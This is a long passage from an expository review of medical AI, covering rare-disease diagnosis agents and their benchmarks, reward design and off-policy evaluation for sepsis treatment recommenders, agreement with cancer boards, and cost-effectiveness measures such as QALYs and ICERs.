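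*A Versatile AI Agent for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Risk Gene Prioritization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that even advanced models cannot distinguish common from rare diseases. That is hard to reconcile with Chen's data, in which GPT-5 did so with an AUC of 0.905. However, the two groups used different cases, and a yes-or-no answer depends on a threshold, while an AUC does not. The risk scores that two of Chen's models gave the same patient differed by as much as 26 points on average, so a threshold that suited one model would have misclassified many patients for another. The claim is probably too broad, but a doctor who asks a chatbot "is this rare?" may still get an unreliable answer.

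### Systems built for rare diseases

Several groups have built systems around language models to correct these weaknesses. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) presents DeepRare, in which a central language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, directs more than 40 tools. The system converts the findings in a doctor's notes into standard terms, searches the web and medical databases, and looks for similar patients among 67,795 solved cases. It then drafts a list of diseases, searches for evidence on each, and removes those the evidence doesn't support.

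*A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes RareSeek-R1, a further-trained version of DeepSeek-R1. It was trained first on 149,341 texts about rare diseases, including 48,852 hospital records and 34,666 synthetic cases, and then on 17,477 worked examples of diagnostic reasoning. In a third stage, the model draws on a knowledge graph of genes, findings and diseases.

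RareLens combines diagnoses from several language models and learns how much weight to give each answer. The models' answers included an average of 26.7 different diseases per patient at the first visit.

Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, left the model unchanged and wrote it a long set of instructions. Their system, liteOdyssey, began with an expert's description of how to work through a case. A model followed the instructions on 50 practice cases, a second model criticised its reasoning, and clinicians decided which proposed changes to accept. The researchers stopped revising the instructions after 42 rounds.

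The table gives the share of patients for whom each system put the right disease first.

| System | Test cases | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRare, findings only | Average over several datasets | 57.2% | 33.4%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning |
| DeepRare, findings and genes | 168 patients in Shanghai | 69.1% | 55.9%, Exomiser |
| DeepRare, findings and genes | 162 patients in Hunan | 63.6% | 58.0%, Exomiser |
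| RareSeek-R1 | 283 records from outside hospitals | 71.9% | 57.8%, GPT-5 |
| RareSeek-R1 | 1,197 public cases, findings only | 39.2% | 35.3%, GPT-5 |
| RareLens, first visit | 8,567 cases | 65.5% | 57.1%, GPT-5 |
| RareLens, after test results | 8,567 cases | 88.4% | 81.0%, GPT-5 |
| liteOdyssey | 1,243 public cases | 59.3% | 26.5%, GPT-5.4 alone |
| liteOdyssey | 515 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network | 20.4% | 16.7%, GPT-5.3 alone |

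The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because the patients differ so much. DeepRare's score alone ranged from 78% on 40 published cases to 29% on American hospital records.

In the last two rows, the instructions that more than doubled accuracy on public cases raised it by only 3.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 6.8) among the network's patients. That is about 19 people out of 515, even after Nguyen and colleagues had adapted the instructions with 50 of those patients. Physicians who did not know which system had produced an answer judged the diagnosis exactly right for 31.8% of patients with liteOdyssey and 26.6% without it, so the gain is probably real but small. Public cases often come from papers that describe a disease clearly, whereas the network's patients tend to match published descriptions poorly, as the SHEPHERD results showed.

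In one comparison, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 64.4% of 163 cases from the Shanghai hospital, while five physicians with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases averaged 54.6%. The physicians could use search engines but not AI tools. They worked from the same lists of standardised findings as DeepRare and could not see the patients or ask questions, so the result shows that DeepRare is good at interpreting such lists.

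Liu's system, Hygieia, starts with a small classifier that estimates whether the disease is common or rare. Common cases go straight to a language model, and rare ones go through a longer process with searches and a second model that checks the answer. If the classifier mistakes a rare disease for a common one, Hygieia skips the searches and the check. Liu and colleagues report that Hygieia beat the best of three physicians by 12.5% on diagnosis and 60% on finding the responsible gene. There were only 13 diagnosis questions and 10 gene questions, so the percentages would match nine correct answers against eight, and eight against five.

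### Exomiser as the comparison

Exomiser filters a patient's genetic variants by how rare and how damaging they are, and scores how well each remaining gene's known effects match the patient's findings. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025) found that language models lagged behind established programs like Exomiser. Newer results seem to reverse this finding, but they depend heavily on what information each program receives.

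In Yang's 4,306 internal cases, which were ordinary hospital records, Exomiser ranked the right disease first 5.7% of the time, compared with 68.4% for RareSeek-R1. But Exomiser can't process the text of a record, so it worked from a list of findings that another program had extracted, many of them irrelevant, and had no genetic data. When RareSeek-R1 also had to work from extracted findings, its accuracy fell to 19.2%. In the public cases, where experts had chosen the findings, Exomiser had the right disease in its top ten 57.5% of the time and RareSeek-R1 57.7%.

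Yang and colleagues argue that full records contain evidence that lists of findings omit, such as family history, scans and the response to treatment. This is surely true, and it gives language models a real advantage. However, the evidence they cite also includes earlier genetic findings, and a treatment can reveal what the doctor already suspected. A model that reads such a record may be partly repeating a doctor's diagnosis, much as the X-ray network recognised collapsed lungs by the drains used to treat them. A fairer test of early diagnosis would use only the part of each record written before anyone mentioned the disease.

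Exomiser is a much stronger competitor when genetic data are available, as the two DeepRare rows show. The two systems differ there by about 22 patients in Shanghai and 9 in Hunan. DeepRare also runs Exomiser as one of its tools, so the comparison measures what the language model and its searches add to Exomiser's ranking and doesn't show that a hospital could do without Exomiser.

### How the list returns

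DeepRare can search the whole internet, but it only considers diseases whose names are similar enough to one in Orphanet or OMIM, two catalogues of known diseases. It discards any other candidate before checking it. If it rejects every candidate, it starts again with a wider search, repeating this until at least one disease is left.

*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) therefore classes DeepRare as a system that picks one disease from a fixed list of 3,134, although that figure counts only the diseases in the test cases and the catalogues contain more. The list is far longer than CheXNeXt's 14 findings, and its maintainers add to it, but DeepRare still gives a patient with a new disease the name of a known one. It also misdiagnoses a patient with influenza, because every disease it names is supposed to be rare. Misdiagnosing common diseases matters less for the patients Zhao and colleagues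 intend the system for, who are already suspected of having a rare disease.

In the group's error analysis, three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which DeepRare's top five diagnoses did not include the right disease. In 41% the system had given the wrong weight to certain findings, and in 38.5% it had chosen a disease that closely resembles the right one. For instance, it often confused a disorder of the gene *CTCF* with Cornelia de Lange syndrome. Factual errors accounted for only 2.5%. A doctor who got a wrong answer like these for a patient with a new disease would probably find it well argued and supported by genuine references.

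DeepRare's library of solved cases has a similar limit, because a new disease has no solved cases to retrieve. On one public set of 370 cases, according to Nguyen and colleagues, DeepRare was right 39.5% of the time without the library and 51.6% to 56.0% with it.

### When none of the answers fits

Researchers can test whether a model notices a missing answer by removing the correct one. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in exam questions with "None of the other answers" and kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. All six models scored lower on the changed questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4% and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.6%.

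Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would score the same on both versions, since the medicine hasn't changed. That seems too strong, because the new version requires a model to judge that even the best remaining option is wrong, not just to find the best one. A careful student might also lose marks on the new version, and the study had no human comparison. Still, the result measures whether a model can judge that the right answer isn't on the list, which is important for diagnosis and which a softmax over fixed diseases leaves out.

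Newer models do better on tests of this kind. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional*, a 2026 preprint, reused MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 questions. Griot and colleagues had used it in 2025 to argue that language models lack the self-knowledge that medical reasoning requires. For some of the questions, the correct choice is an option stating that all the others are wrong, and some questions can't be answered at all.

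| | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-4.1 nano is a small model, so only part of the difference between the columns comes from a year of progress. GPT-5.5 still failed to notice about a third of the missing answers and nearly half of the unanswerable questions, and it still gave its wrong answers with high confidence.

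Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, instead removed the images from 175 *New England Journal of Medicine* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without them. Guessing among the five options should give 20%. GPT-5 and o3 each got 37.7% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 37.1%, perhaps because they had seen some of the questions in training or had learned which diagnoses tend to be correct in such questions. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer.

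The group then replaced one of the wrong options with "Unknown". Without the image that would have been an honest choice, but accuracy went up by 5 to 8 percentage points. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models treated "Unknown" as one more option to rule out. The arithmetic supports them. GPT-5 spread its 62.3% of wrong answers over four options, or about 15.6% each. If it ignored "Unknown" and divided that share among the other options in proportion, its accuracy would rise to

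$$\frac{37.7}{100-15.6} \approx 44.7\%$$

a gain of 7 points. The measured gain for GPT-5 was 5.25 points.

### Why these scores reward guessing

The model that refused came last on that test. Most benchmarks would also have ranked it last, because they give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average and refusing scores 0. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by always guessing, even when $p$ is only 1%. A developer who trains a model on such a score, or just keeps the highest-scoring version, selects for guessing.

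Taking away $k$ points for a wrong answer changes this. A guess is then worth $p - k(1-p)$, so the model should answer only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k = 4$ the limit is 0.8, the same as under Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining. Even $k = 1$ would change the ranking in Gu's test. GPT-5 would score 37.7 − 62.3 = −24.6 if it answered every question, and GPT-4o would score +3.4 if it refused every question it didn't get right.

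A penalty rewards caution, but it wouldn't show whether a model can recognise a new disease, because every patient in the tests of DeepRare, RareSeek-R1 and liteOdyssey has an established diagnosis. The answer "this matches no known disease" would be wrong for all of them, so a model wouldn't score lower for never giving it. Measuring this ability requires cases for which that answer is right.

Questions with a missing option don't provide such cases either, because the disease that Bedi and colleagues removed from the options was a known one. A model could recognise it from the description and then notice that it wasn't among the choices, which it couldn't do with a new disease.

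### Diseases newer than the model

Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers discover 260 to 280 rare genetic diseases a year. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* points out that a model's knowledge typically ends with its training data. A year-old model will therefore have missed a few hundred of these diseases unless it can search.

The liteOdyssey study comes closest to measuring this, and its results show that searching can make up for much of what a model never learned. It includes 150 cases whose diseases Nguyen and colleagues could not link to an entry in Orphanet, which they take as a sign that a disease is recent or poorly indexed. GPT-5.4 alone put the right disease first in 10.7% of these cases, and liteOdyssey did so in 60.7%. Under stricter name matching, GPT-5.4 alone scored 6.0%, which rose to 30.7% with access to medical databases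 and papers, and to 60.7% with the full instructions.

But a disease missing from Orphanet isn't necessarily newer than the model. GPT-5.4 named about 16 of the 150 diseases from memory, so its training data probably included at least some of them. All 150 also had entries in OMIM, which the scoring relied on, so they were already known to medicine, though some may have been absent from the model's training data. None of these evaluations reports separate results for diseases first described after the model's training ended.

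Such a test looks feasible. Researchers could collect cases from papers that first described a disease after a model's cut-off date, and run the model with its searches limited to material published before that date. The best answer would be that the findings fit no known disease, perhaps with the gene or organ system most likely to be involved. The test would also need patients with unusual forms of known diseases, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by calling every unusual case a new disease. A second run with unrestricted searches would show how quickly the system starts recognizing a disease after publication.

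Invented diseases would give more certainty that the model hadn't seen the answer, but they are harder to construct. An invented patient may happen to fit a real disease, or may have findings that no disease could produce together. A model could detect that impossible combination without recognising a new disease. Asking a model about an invented disease by name instead tests whether it makes up facts about it. With real discoveries, about 270 diseases from one year and two published patients for each would give about 540 test cases, more than the 515 in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network study.

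## What does a treatment recommender learn from its reward?

Later tests can often confirm a diagnosis, but nobody can see how the same patient would have fared on a different dose. Treatment records therefore contain no correct answers to use as labels. Developers can instead train a system on records of what doctors did, using a reward that scores how each patient fared, to find the decisions that lead to high scores.

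Much of this research concerns sepsis, in which blood pressure can fall so low that organs fail. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment deprives the organs of blood, while excess fluid collects in the tissues and damages them. Doctors disagree about the right balance, so a system that could learn it from past patients' records would be valuable.

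### Learning from records alone

Reinforcement learning treats care as a sequence of decisions. At step $t$ the patient is in a *state* $s_t$, the doctor takes an *action* $a_t$, and the system receives a reward $r_t$. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its value is the total reward that it would earn on average:

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

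The discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less.

A treatment recommender has to learn only from past treatment, because a hospital can't let it experiment on patients the way a chess program can lose a million games while learning. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) calls this batch reinforcement learning. The *behaviour policy* is how the doctors in the records usually treated patients. *Off-policy evaluation* uses those records to estimate how patients would have fared under a different policy.

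### The AI Clinician

In the best-known example, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a system on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering program sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar measurements, and each group became a state. Each of the two treatments had five dose levels, so there were 25 possible actions. The only reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

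The group used 80% of the admissions to count how often each action in each state led to each other state. It ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times. These counts give a probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$, and the best possible value of each state then satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

where $R(s')$ is the reward for reaching $s'$ and $\gamma$ was 0.99. The computer starts with a random policy, calculates its value, switches each state to the action with the highest expected value, and repeats this until nothing changes.

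The group built 500 models from different clusterings, chose the one with the best lower confidence bound, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. Its policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. It would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors. Deaths were least common among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the recommended ones.

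To see how large the claimed improvement is, it helps to turn these values into death rates. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give a rough conversion for a stay of $T$ steps and a death rate of $m$:

$$V \approx 100\,\gamma^{T}(1-2m)$$

With $T = 14$, about the average in the Boston data, the doctors' 56.9 implies that 17% of patients die, close to the 16.4% who died in the test hospitals. The policy's 84.5 implies about 1%. Even without the discount, it would imply 8%, half the real rate. Komorowski's group noted that 10 to 15 years of attempts at new treatments had failed to reduce deaths from sepsis. An overestimate is much more likely than different doses of two familiar treatments preventing most of these deaths.

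### What survival at 90 days leaves out

The reward is 100 points whether a patient goes home healthy or leaves hospital with permanent brain damage and needs dialysis. Hours of dangerously low blood pressure don't reduce it unless the patient later dies. The reward also doesn't depend on what the patient wanted. Komorowski's group excluded patients whose treatment had apparently been withdrawn, because their doctors were no longer trying to maximise survival. Excluding them makes sense for this objective, but it also removed many of the cases in which comfort had come to matter more than a longer life.

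Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, object that a reward given only at the end prevents the system from learning how the drugs affect blood pressure. They built their own version of the model from 5,366 patients and plotted its advice for one of them. This patient's mean arterial pressure was below the recommended 65 mm Hg for much of the time between hours 20 and 35, yet the model advised no treatment.

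Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, reply that this was a different model, trained on a small part of their data, and that a single chosen patient proves little. They add that the patient's real doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours, probably for a reason not recorded in the data. They chose survival as the reward because it is what matters to patients, and they cite trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse survival.

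The argument for rewarding survival rather than blood pressure is convincing, but survival is also an incomplete target. And because the reward comes only once, after a dozen or more decisions, it is very hard to tell which decisions helped.

### Two patients in one state

The AI Clinician gives the same advice to everyone in a state, so anything that the 750 groups don't separate can't affect the treatment. Suppose that a fifth of the patients in one state have a heart problem that shows up on an ultrasound scan but not in the 48 variables. Extra fluid lowers the risk of death from 20% to 10% for most patients but raises it from 20% to 40% for those with the heart problem. If everyone got the fluid, the average risk would be

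$$0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 16\%$$

which is better than 20%, so the best policy for this state doubles the risk for one patient in five. The records may make the advice look even safer. Doctors who had seen the scans would have given fluid mainly to the other patients, and the recorded death rate after fluid would be closer to 10%.

The states also leave out most of a patient's history. Jeter and colleagues describe how a four-hour summary can hide the order of events. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses, the doctor starts a vasopressor, and the pressure recovers, all within the same four hours. The summary may then show a normal pressure and a vasopressor. A system could learn from this to give the drug to patients who don't need it.

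Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, tested how much the grouping matters, using sepsis records from the same Boston database. They sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. A patient's recommended dose could therefore depend on an arbitrary setting in the software. Komorowski's group later chose the clustering with the highest estimated value out of 500, but the problem remains because a high estimate can come from luck.

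Policies trained on these data also tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Many such patients had died despite aggressive treatment, and because nearly all of them had received it, the algorithm had no evidence against doing nothing. The AI Clinician's rule against rare transitions was meant to prevent this kind of mistake. Komorowski and colleagues report that in 513 of the 750 states, it recommended an action that doctors had chosen more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, almost a third, it recommended something doctors seldom did.

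The policy also depends on which actions the system can take. When Gottesman and colleagues let a system decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator, it chose ventilation noticeably more often than doctors had. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only care it could give. The excess disappeared once it could also give fluids and vasopressors.

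### Grading a policy that nobody followed

The claim that the AI Clinician outperformed doctors depends on a method called *importance sampling*. It reuses the records of real patients but gives more weight to those whose treatment resembled the new policy. The weight of a patient's record is

$$w = \prod_{t=0}^{T} \frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_e$ and $\pi_b$ are the probabilities of the recorded action under the new policy and under the doctors' behaviour. If the new policy allows only one action per state, the weight falls to zero the first time the doctor did something else.

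Very few long stays pass this test. If doctors agree with the policy half the time, independently at each step, only 1 in 8,192 stays of 13 steps matches throughout, compared with 1 in 16 stays of four steps. Gottesman and colleagues found that of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had any weight. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, while the usual stay was 13. Even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients could be used.

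With one version of this method, the policy that seemed best was never to give either treatment. That estimate is based only on patients who received neither, and they were less ill to begin with. Jeter and colleagues noticed the same result in the AI Clinician paper, where a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' decisions in most of the 500 models.

Komorowski and colleagues answer that the AI Clinician can't have benefited from this bias, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. That rules out the simplest version of the objection, but a policy can recommend a lot of medication and still get its score from a few short, unusual stays. The developers had tried to avoid zero weights by giving the recommended action a 99% probability and dividing the other 1% equally among the remaining 24 actions. If the doctor was equally likely to choose the recommended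 dose or the one actually given, a single disagreement still makes a record's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would.

The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the advice is no stronger. Gottesman and colleagues plotted deaths against the gap between given and recommended doses for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Both produced the same U-shaped curve as the learned policy. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were so small that a large gap usually meant a large dose.

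### Penalties for four dangerous decisions

Members of the original team later checked the AI Clinician's advice directly. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and earlier research to define four decisions that would usually be dangerous, then counted how often doctors had made these decisions in the Boston data. Pressures are in mm Hg.

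| Dangerous decision | Times the situation arose | How often doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with arterial pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Highest vasopressor dose, with arterial pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, with low pressure in both the arteries and the central veins | 661 | 53.8% |
| Highest fluid dose, with normal arterial pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37.4% |

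The original AI Clinician recommended the first, second and fourth decisions significantly less often than doctors had made them. For the third, the difference could have been due to chance. In total, doctors made these decisions 21,489 times, and the AI Clinician would have made them 20,079 times.

The group then retrained the system with a reward that subtracted 30 points for each dangerous decision. The new policy recommended more low-dose vasopressor and made 18,929 dangerous decisions, 12% fewer than the doctors. This result is good evidence that the reward affects the advice. The change also answers part of Jeter's criticism, since the system now loses points for leaving very low blood pressure untreated.

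The retrained system still makes 88 dangerous decisions for every 100 by doctors, a much smaller improvement in safety than the paper's language suggests. One likely reason is that the policy has to treat all patients grouped into the same state alike. If some have a pressure of 50 and others 60, the penalty applies to only some of them. "Dangerous" is also a proxy, since doctors left low pressure untreated more often in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and may have been right to do so.

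Survival and death are 200 points apart on the AI Clinician's original scale, so a 30-point penalty means that one dangerous decision is justified only if it raises the patient's chance of survival by at least 15 percentage points. Festor and colleagues settled on 30 by trial and error, because smaller penalties were not enough to change the policy. Nobody seems to have asked whether doctors or patients would accept that tradeoff.

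The study's estimates of policy value are also hard to believe: 99.5 for the original system, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. If the scale was still 100 points for survival and −100 for death, these estimates imply that the original system would save almost every patient and that half of the doctors' patients would die. The actual 90-day death rate in the Boston data was 18.9%.

### Points along the way

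Intermediate rewards give a system more to learn from than a single result at the end, but they can easily outweigh that result. Suppose a developer adds 1 point for every hour in which blood pressure is above 65. Over 120 hours, a policy that keeps the pressure above 65 the whole time earns 60 points more than one that does so half the time. If survival and death are 200 points apart, those 60 points equal the reward for raising the survival rate by 30 percentage points.

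Rewarding changes instead of levels avoids this accumulation. If $b_t$ is the blood pressure at step $t$ and there is no discount, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (b_{t+1}-b_t) = b_T - b_0$$

so a rise followed by an equal fall earns nothing, and only the final pressure matters. The developer still has to decide how much a unit of blood pressure is worth compared with a life.

A badly chosen intermediate reward can also favour overtreatment. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that is rewarded when the antibiotics it recommends cover the bacteria in an infected knee replacement. The most reliable way to earn that reward is to recommend broad-spectrum antibiotics for every patient, including those who need none. The reward doesn't account for the resistant bacteria this encourages,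 which would harm other patients later.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) instead learns the objective from clinical narratives. This could include goals that are hard to express as a laboratory value. But the reward would also depend on what someone thought worth writing down, and recorded diagnoses have the same weakness as labels.

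### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent study with a mixed reward. It covers a narrower decision than the AI Clinician did. Doctors first treat septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, with norepinephrine and may then add a second vasopressor, vasopressin. The system recommends each hour whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combines death in hospital with blood lactate (a sign that tissues lack oxygen), blood pressure, an organ-failure score and the norepinephrine dose.

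The group trained the system on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The three systems described so far differ in their data and actions as well as their rewards, so only the first two rows of this table come close to showing the effect of the reward alone.

| System | What earns or loses points | How its advice differs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician | Survival at 90 days | Vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for doctors |
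| Retrained AI Clinician | Survival, minus 30 points for each dangerous decision | More low-dose vasopressor than the original |
| Vasopressin system | Survival in hospital, lactate, blood pressure, organ score and norepinephrine dose | Vasopressin for 87% of patients, compared with 31% for doctors |

The system would also have started vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose than doctors did (median 0.20 versus 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute). When doctors' decisions matched its advice, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%) after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. With a death rate of about 41%, that would mean roughly 5 fewer deaths per 100 patients.

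The reward may explain part of the enthusiasm for vasopressin. The drug raises blood pressure and reduces the need for norepinephrine, and both effects can earn points whether or not the patient lives longer. *ABC'S of AI* (2026), a guide to such studies for clinicians, notes that randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found lower doses of other vasopressors but only weak evidence of fewer deaths (relative risk 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). The guide advises caution about a benefit larger than those trials suggest, though it accepts that better timing could matter. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah says the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

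A randomised trial has since tested earlier vasopressin, though not the system's own advice. HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports that hospitals followed a strategy of adding vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached either 0.1 or 0.4. Among 3,959 patients, 31.8% died within 28 days under the early strategy and 33.0% under the late one, and the researchers concluded that starting earlier did not reduce deaths. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, told Europa Press that it is safe to wait to see whether a patient gets worse before giving a costly infusion that may be unnecessary.

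This result counts against the system's advice but doesn't refute it. Among the patients whose care was most likely to differ, 68.0% received vasopressin under the early strategy and 42.7% under the late one. If the drug saved 5 lives per 100 extra patients treated, a difference of 25 percentage points in its use would prevent only about 1.3 deaths per 100 patients, close to the 1.2 in the trial and far too few for a trial of this size to distinguish from chance. The expected difference would be larger if patients who got vasopressin under both strategies benefited from getting it sooner under the early one. The trial also used one fixed threshold for everyone, while the system considers each patient's condition. Only a trial in which some doctors receive the system's advice and others don't could show whether the advice helps.

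A large trial in early septic shock provided a similar indirect test of the AI Clinician's general preference for less fluid and more vasopressor. Clinicians commenting on the trial for the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal noted no difference in deaths at 90 days.

Even good advice helps only if doctors use it well. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examines how critical-care physicians respond to AI advice when choosing from a grid of fluid and vasopressor doses. It groups their choices into doses the AI mentioned, neighbouring doses and all others, and compares them with experts' ratings of each dose. This can show when advice shifts a doctor's decision even though the doctor doesn't accept it outright.

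### Agreement with guidelines and past decisions

Developers can avoid writing a reward by training a system to copy doctors' decisions, or by using a language model that has learned treatment guidelines from text. These systems are usually judged by how often their advice agrees with that of specialists. Agreement is also a proxy, and it can hide failures in the patients who most need individual advice. Suppose the guideline is right for 90% of patients and specialists correctly depart from it for the other 10%. A system that always follows the guideline will agree with the specialists 90% of the time but give the wrong advice for every patient in the remaining 10%.

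*AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (Liu, Wang and He, 2026) reviewed 29 papers on AI and cancer boards, the meetings where specialists from several fields plan a patient's treatment. The systems agreed with the boards in 62% to 76% of cases across several types of cancer. Agreement was higher where guidelines were clear and lower for rare cancers, frail patients and decisions that weighed survival against quality of life. The first recurrent error listed in the review is "guideline over-adherence", in which a system follows the guideline even though something about the patient rules out the recommended treatment.

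That error is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The review cites one study, which compared ChatGPT-5's recommendations with a board's decisions for 179 patients with stage II colon cancer. The two agreed on 70.4% of treatment choices, and on 91.1% of decisions about whether to give further treatment after surgery. In most disagreements, the AI recommended stronger treatment, and agreement was lower for patients who were aged 70 or over or in poor general health. This fits the idea that the AI gave too little weight to frailty. But the review also reports that the tendency towards stronger treatment was most pronounced in younger, healthier patients, who have the fewest reasons to avoid it. It doesn't report how many patients the AI recommended a contraindicated treatment for.

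The review includes similar evidence from a study of gynaecological cancers, in which the AI consistently recommended more aggressive treatment than the boards did, while the specialists more often considered quality of life. Some of these disagreements may come from missing information rather than a wrong objective. Boards sometimes overruled the AI because of other illnesses, earlier side effects or the patient's preference. The AI had not been given this information, so a different objective would not have let it take these factors into account.

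Boards also make mistakes, and a system that matched one perfectly would reproduce them. Different boards can also disagree about the same patient. Liu and colleagues want future studies to measure survival, side effects and quality of life instead of agreement. A system trained on those outcomes would need a reward that combines them, and somebody would have to decide how many extra months of life justify a severe side effect.

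## When does aiming at cost-effectiveness fail the individual patient?

Health economists weigh extra months of life against side effects using the *QALY*, or quality-adjusted life year. One QALY is a year of life in full health. A year in poorer health counts for less, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is no better than death. Two years at 0.9 are worth 1.8 QALYs, and three years at 0.5 are worth 1.5. A treatment system rewarded only for survival would recommend the option that gives three years, whereas rewarding it for QALYs would lead it to recommend the other.

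A health service with a limited budget also has to ask what each QALY costs. The *ICER*, or incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, compares a treatment with the existing one:

$$\text{ICER} = \frac{\Delta C}{\Delta Q}$$

Here $\Delta C$ is the extra cost and $\Delta Q$ is the number of extra QALYs. The service sets a threshold, $\lambda$, which is the most it will pay for one QALY. *Net monetary benefit* uses the threshold to put health and money on one scale:

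$$\text{NMB} = \lambda\,\Delta Q - \Delta C$$

A treatment that adds QALYs has a positive net benefit exactly when its ICER is below the threshold. Net benefit is safer to optimise, because a negative ICER can mean either lower cost and better health or higher cost and worse health, and minimising the ICER does not distinguish between them. Gomez Rossi, Rojas-Perilla and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence as a Decision-Support System*, modelled AI support for diagnosing melanoma in the United States and diabetic eye disease in Brazil. The ICER was negative in both models, and health was nearly the same with or without AI. But AI saved about $9 per person in the American model and cost 61 reais more in the Brazilian one.

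### A treatment refused to everyone

Suppose a new treatment costs £12,000 more than the old one, and the health service pays up to £30,000 per QALY. One patient in five gains 1.5 QALYs from it. The rest gain 0.05, or about 18 days in full health.

| Patients | Share | QALYs gained | ICER | Net benefit per patient treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain | 20% | 1.5 | £8,000 | £33,000 |
| Small gain | 80% | 0.05 | £240,000 | −£10,500 |
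| Everyone | 100% | 0.34 | about £35,300 | −£1,800 |

An analyst who sees only the bottom row will refuse the treatment to everybody, including the patients for whom it is good value. If the service treated only those who gain a lot, the net benefit would average 0.2 × £33,000 = £6,600 per patient across the whole population, before subtracting the cost of identifying who gains a lot.

Relying on averages can also waste money. At a threshold of £36,000, the treatment would pass by a margin of £240 per patient. For every 1,000 patients treated, the service would spend £9.6 million on the 800 who gain 18 days each.

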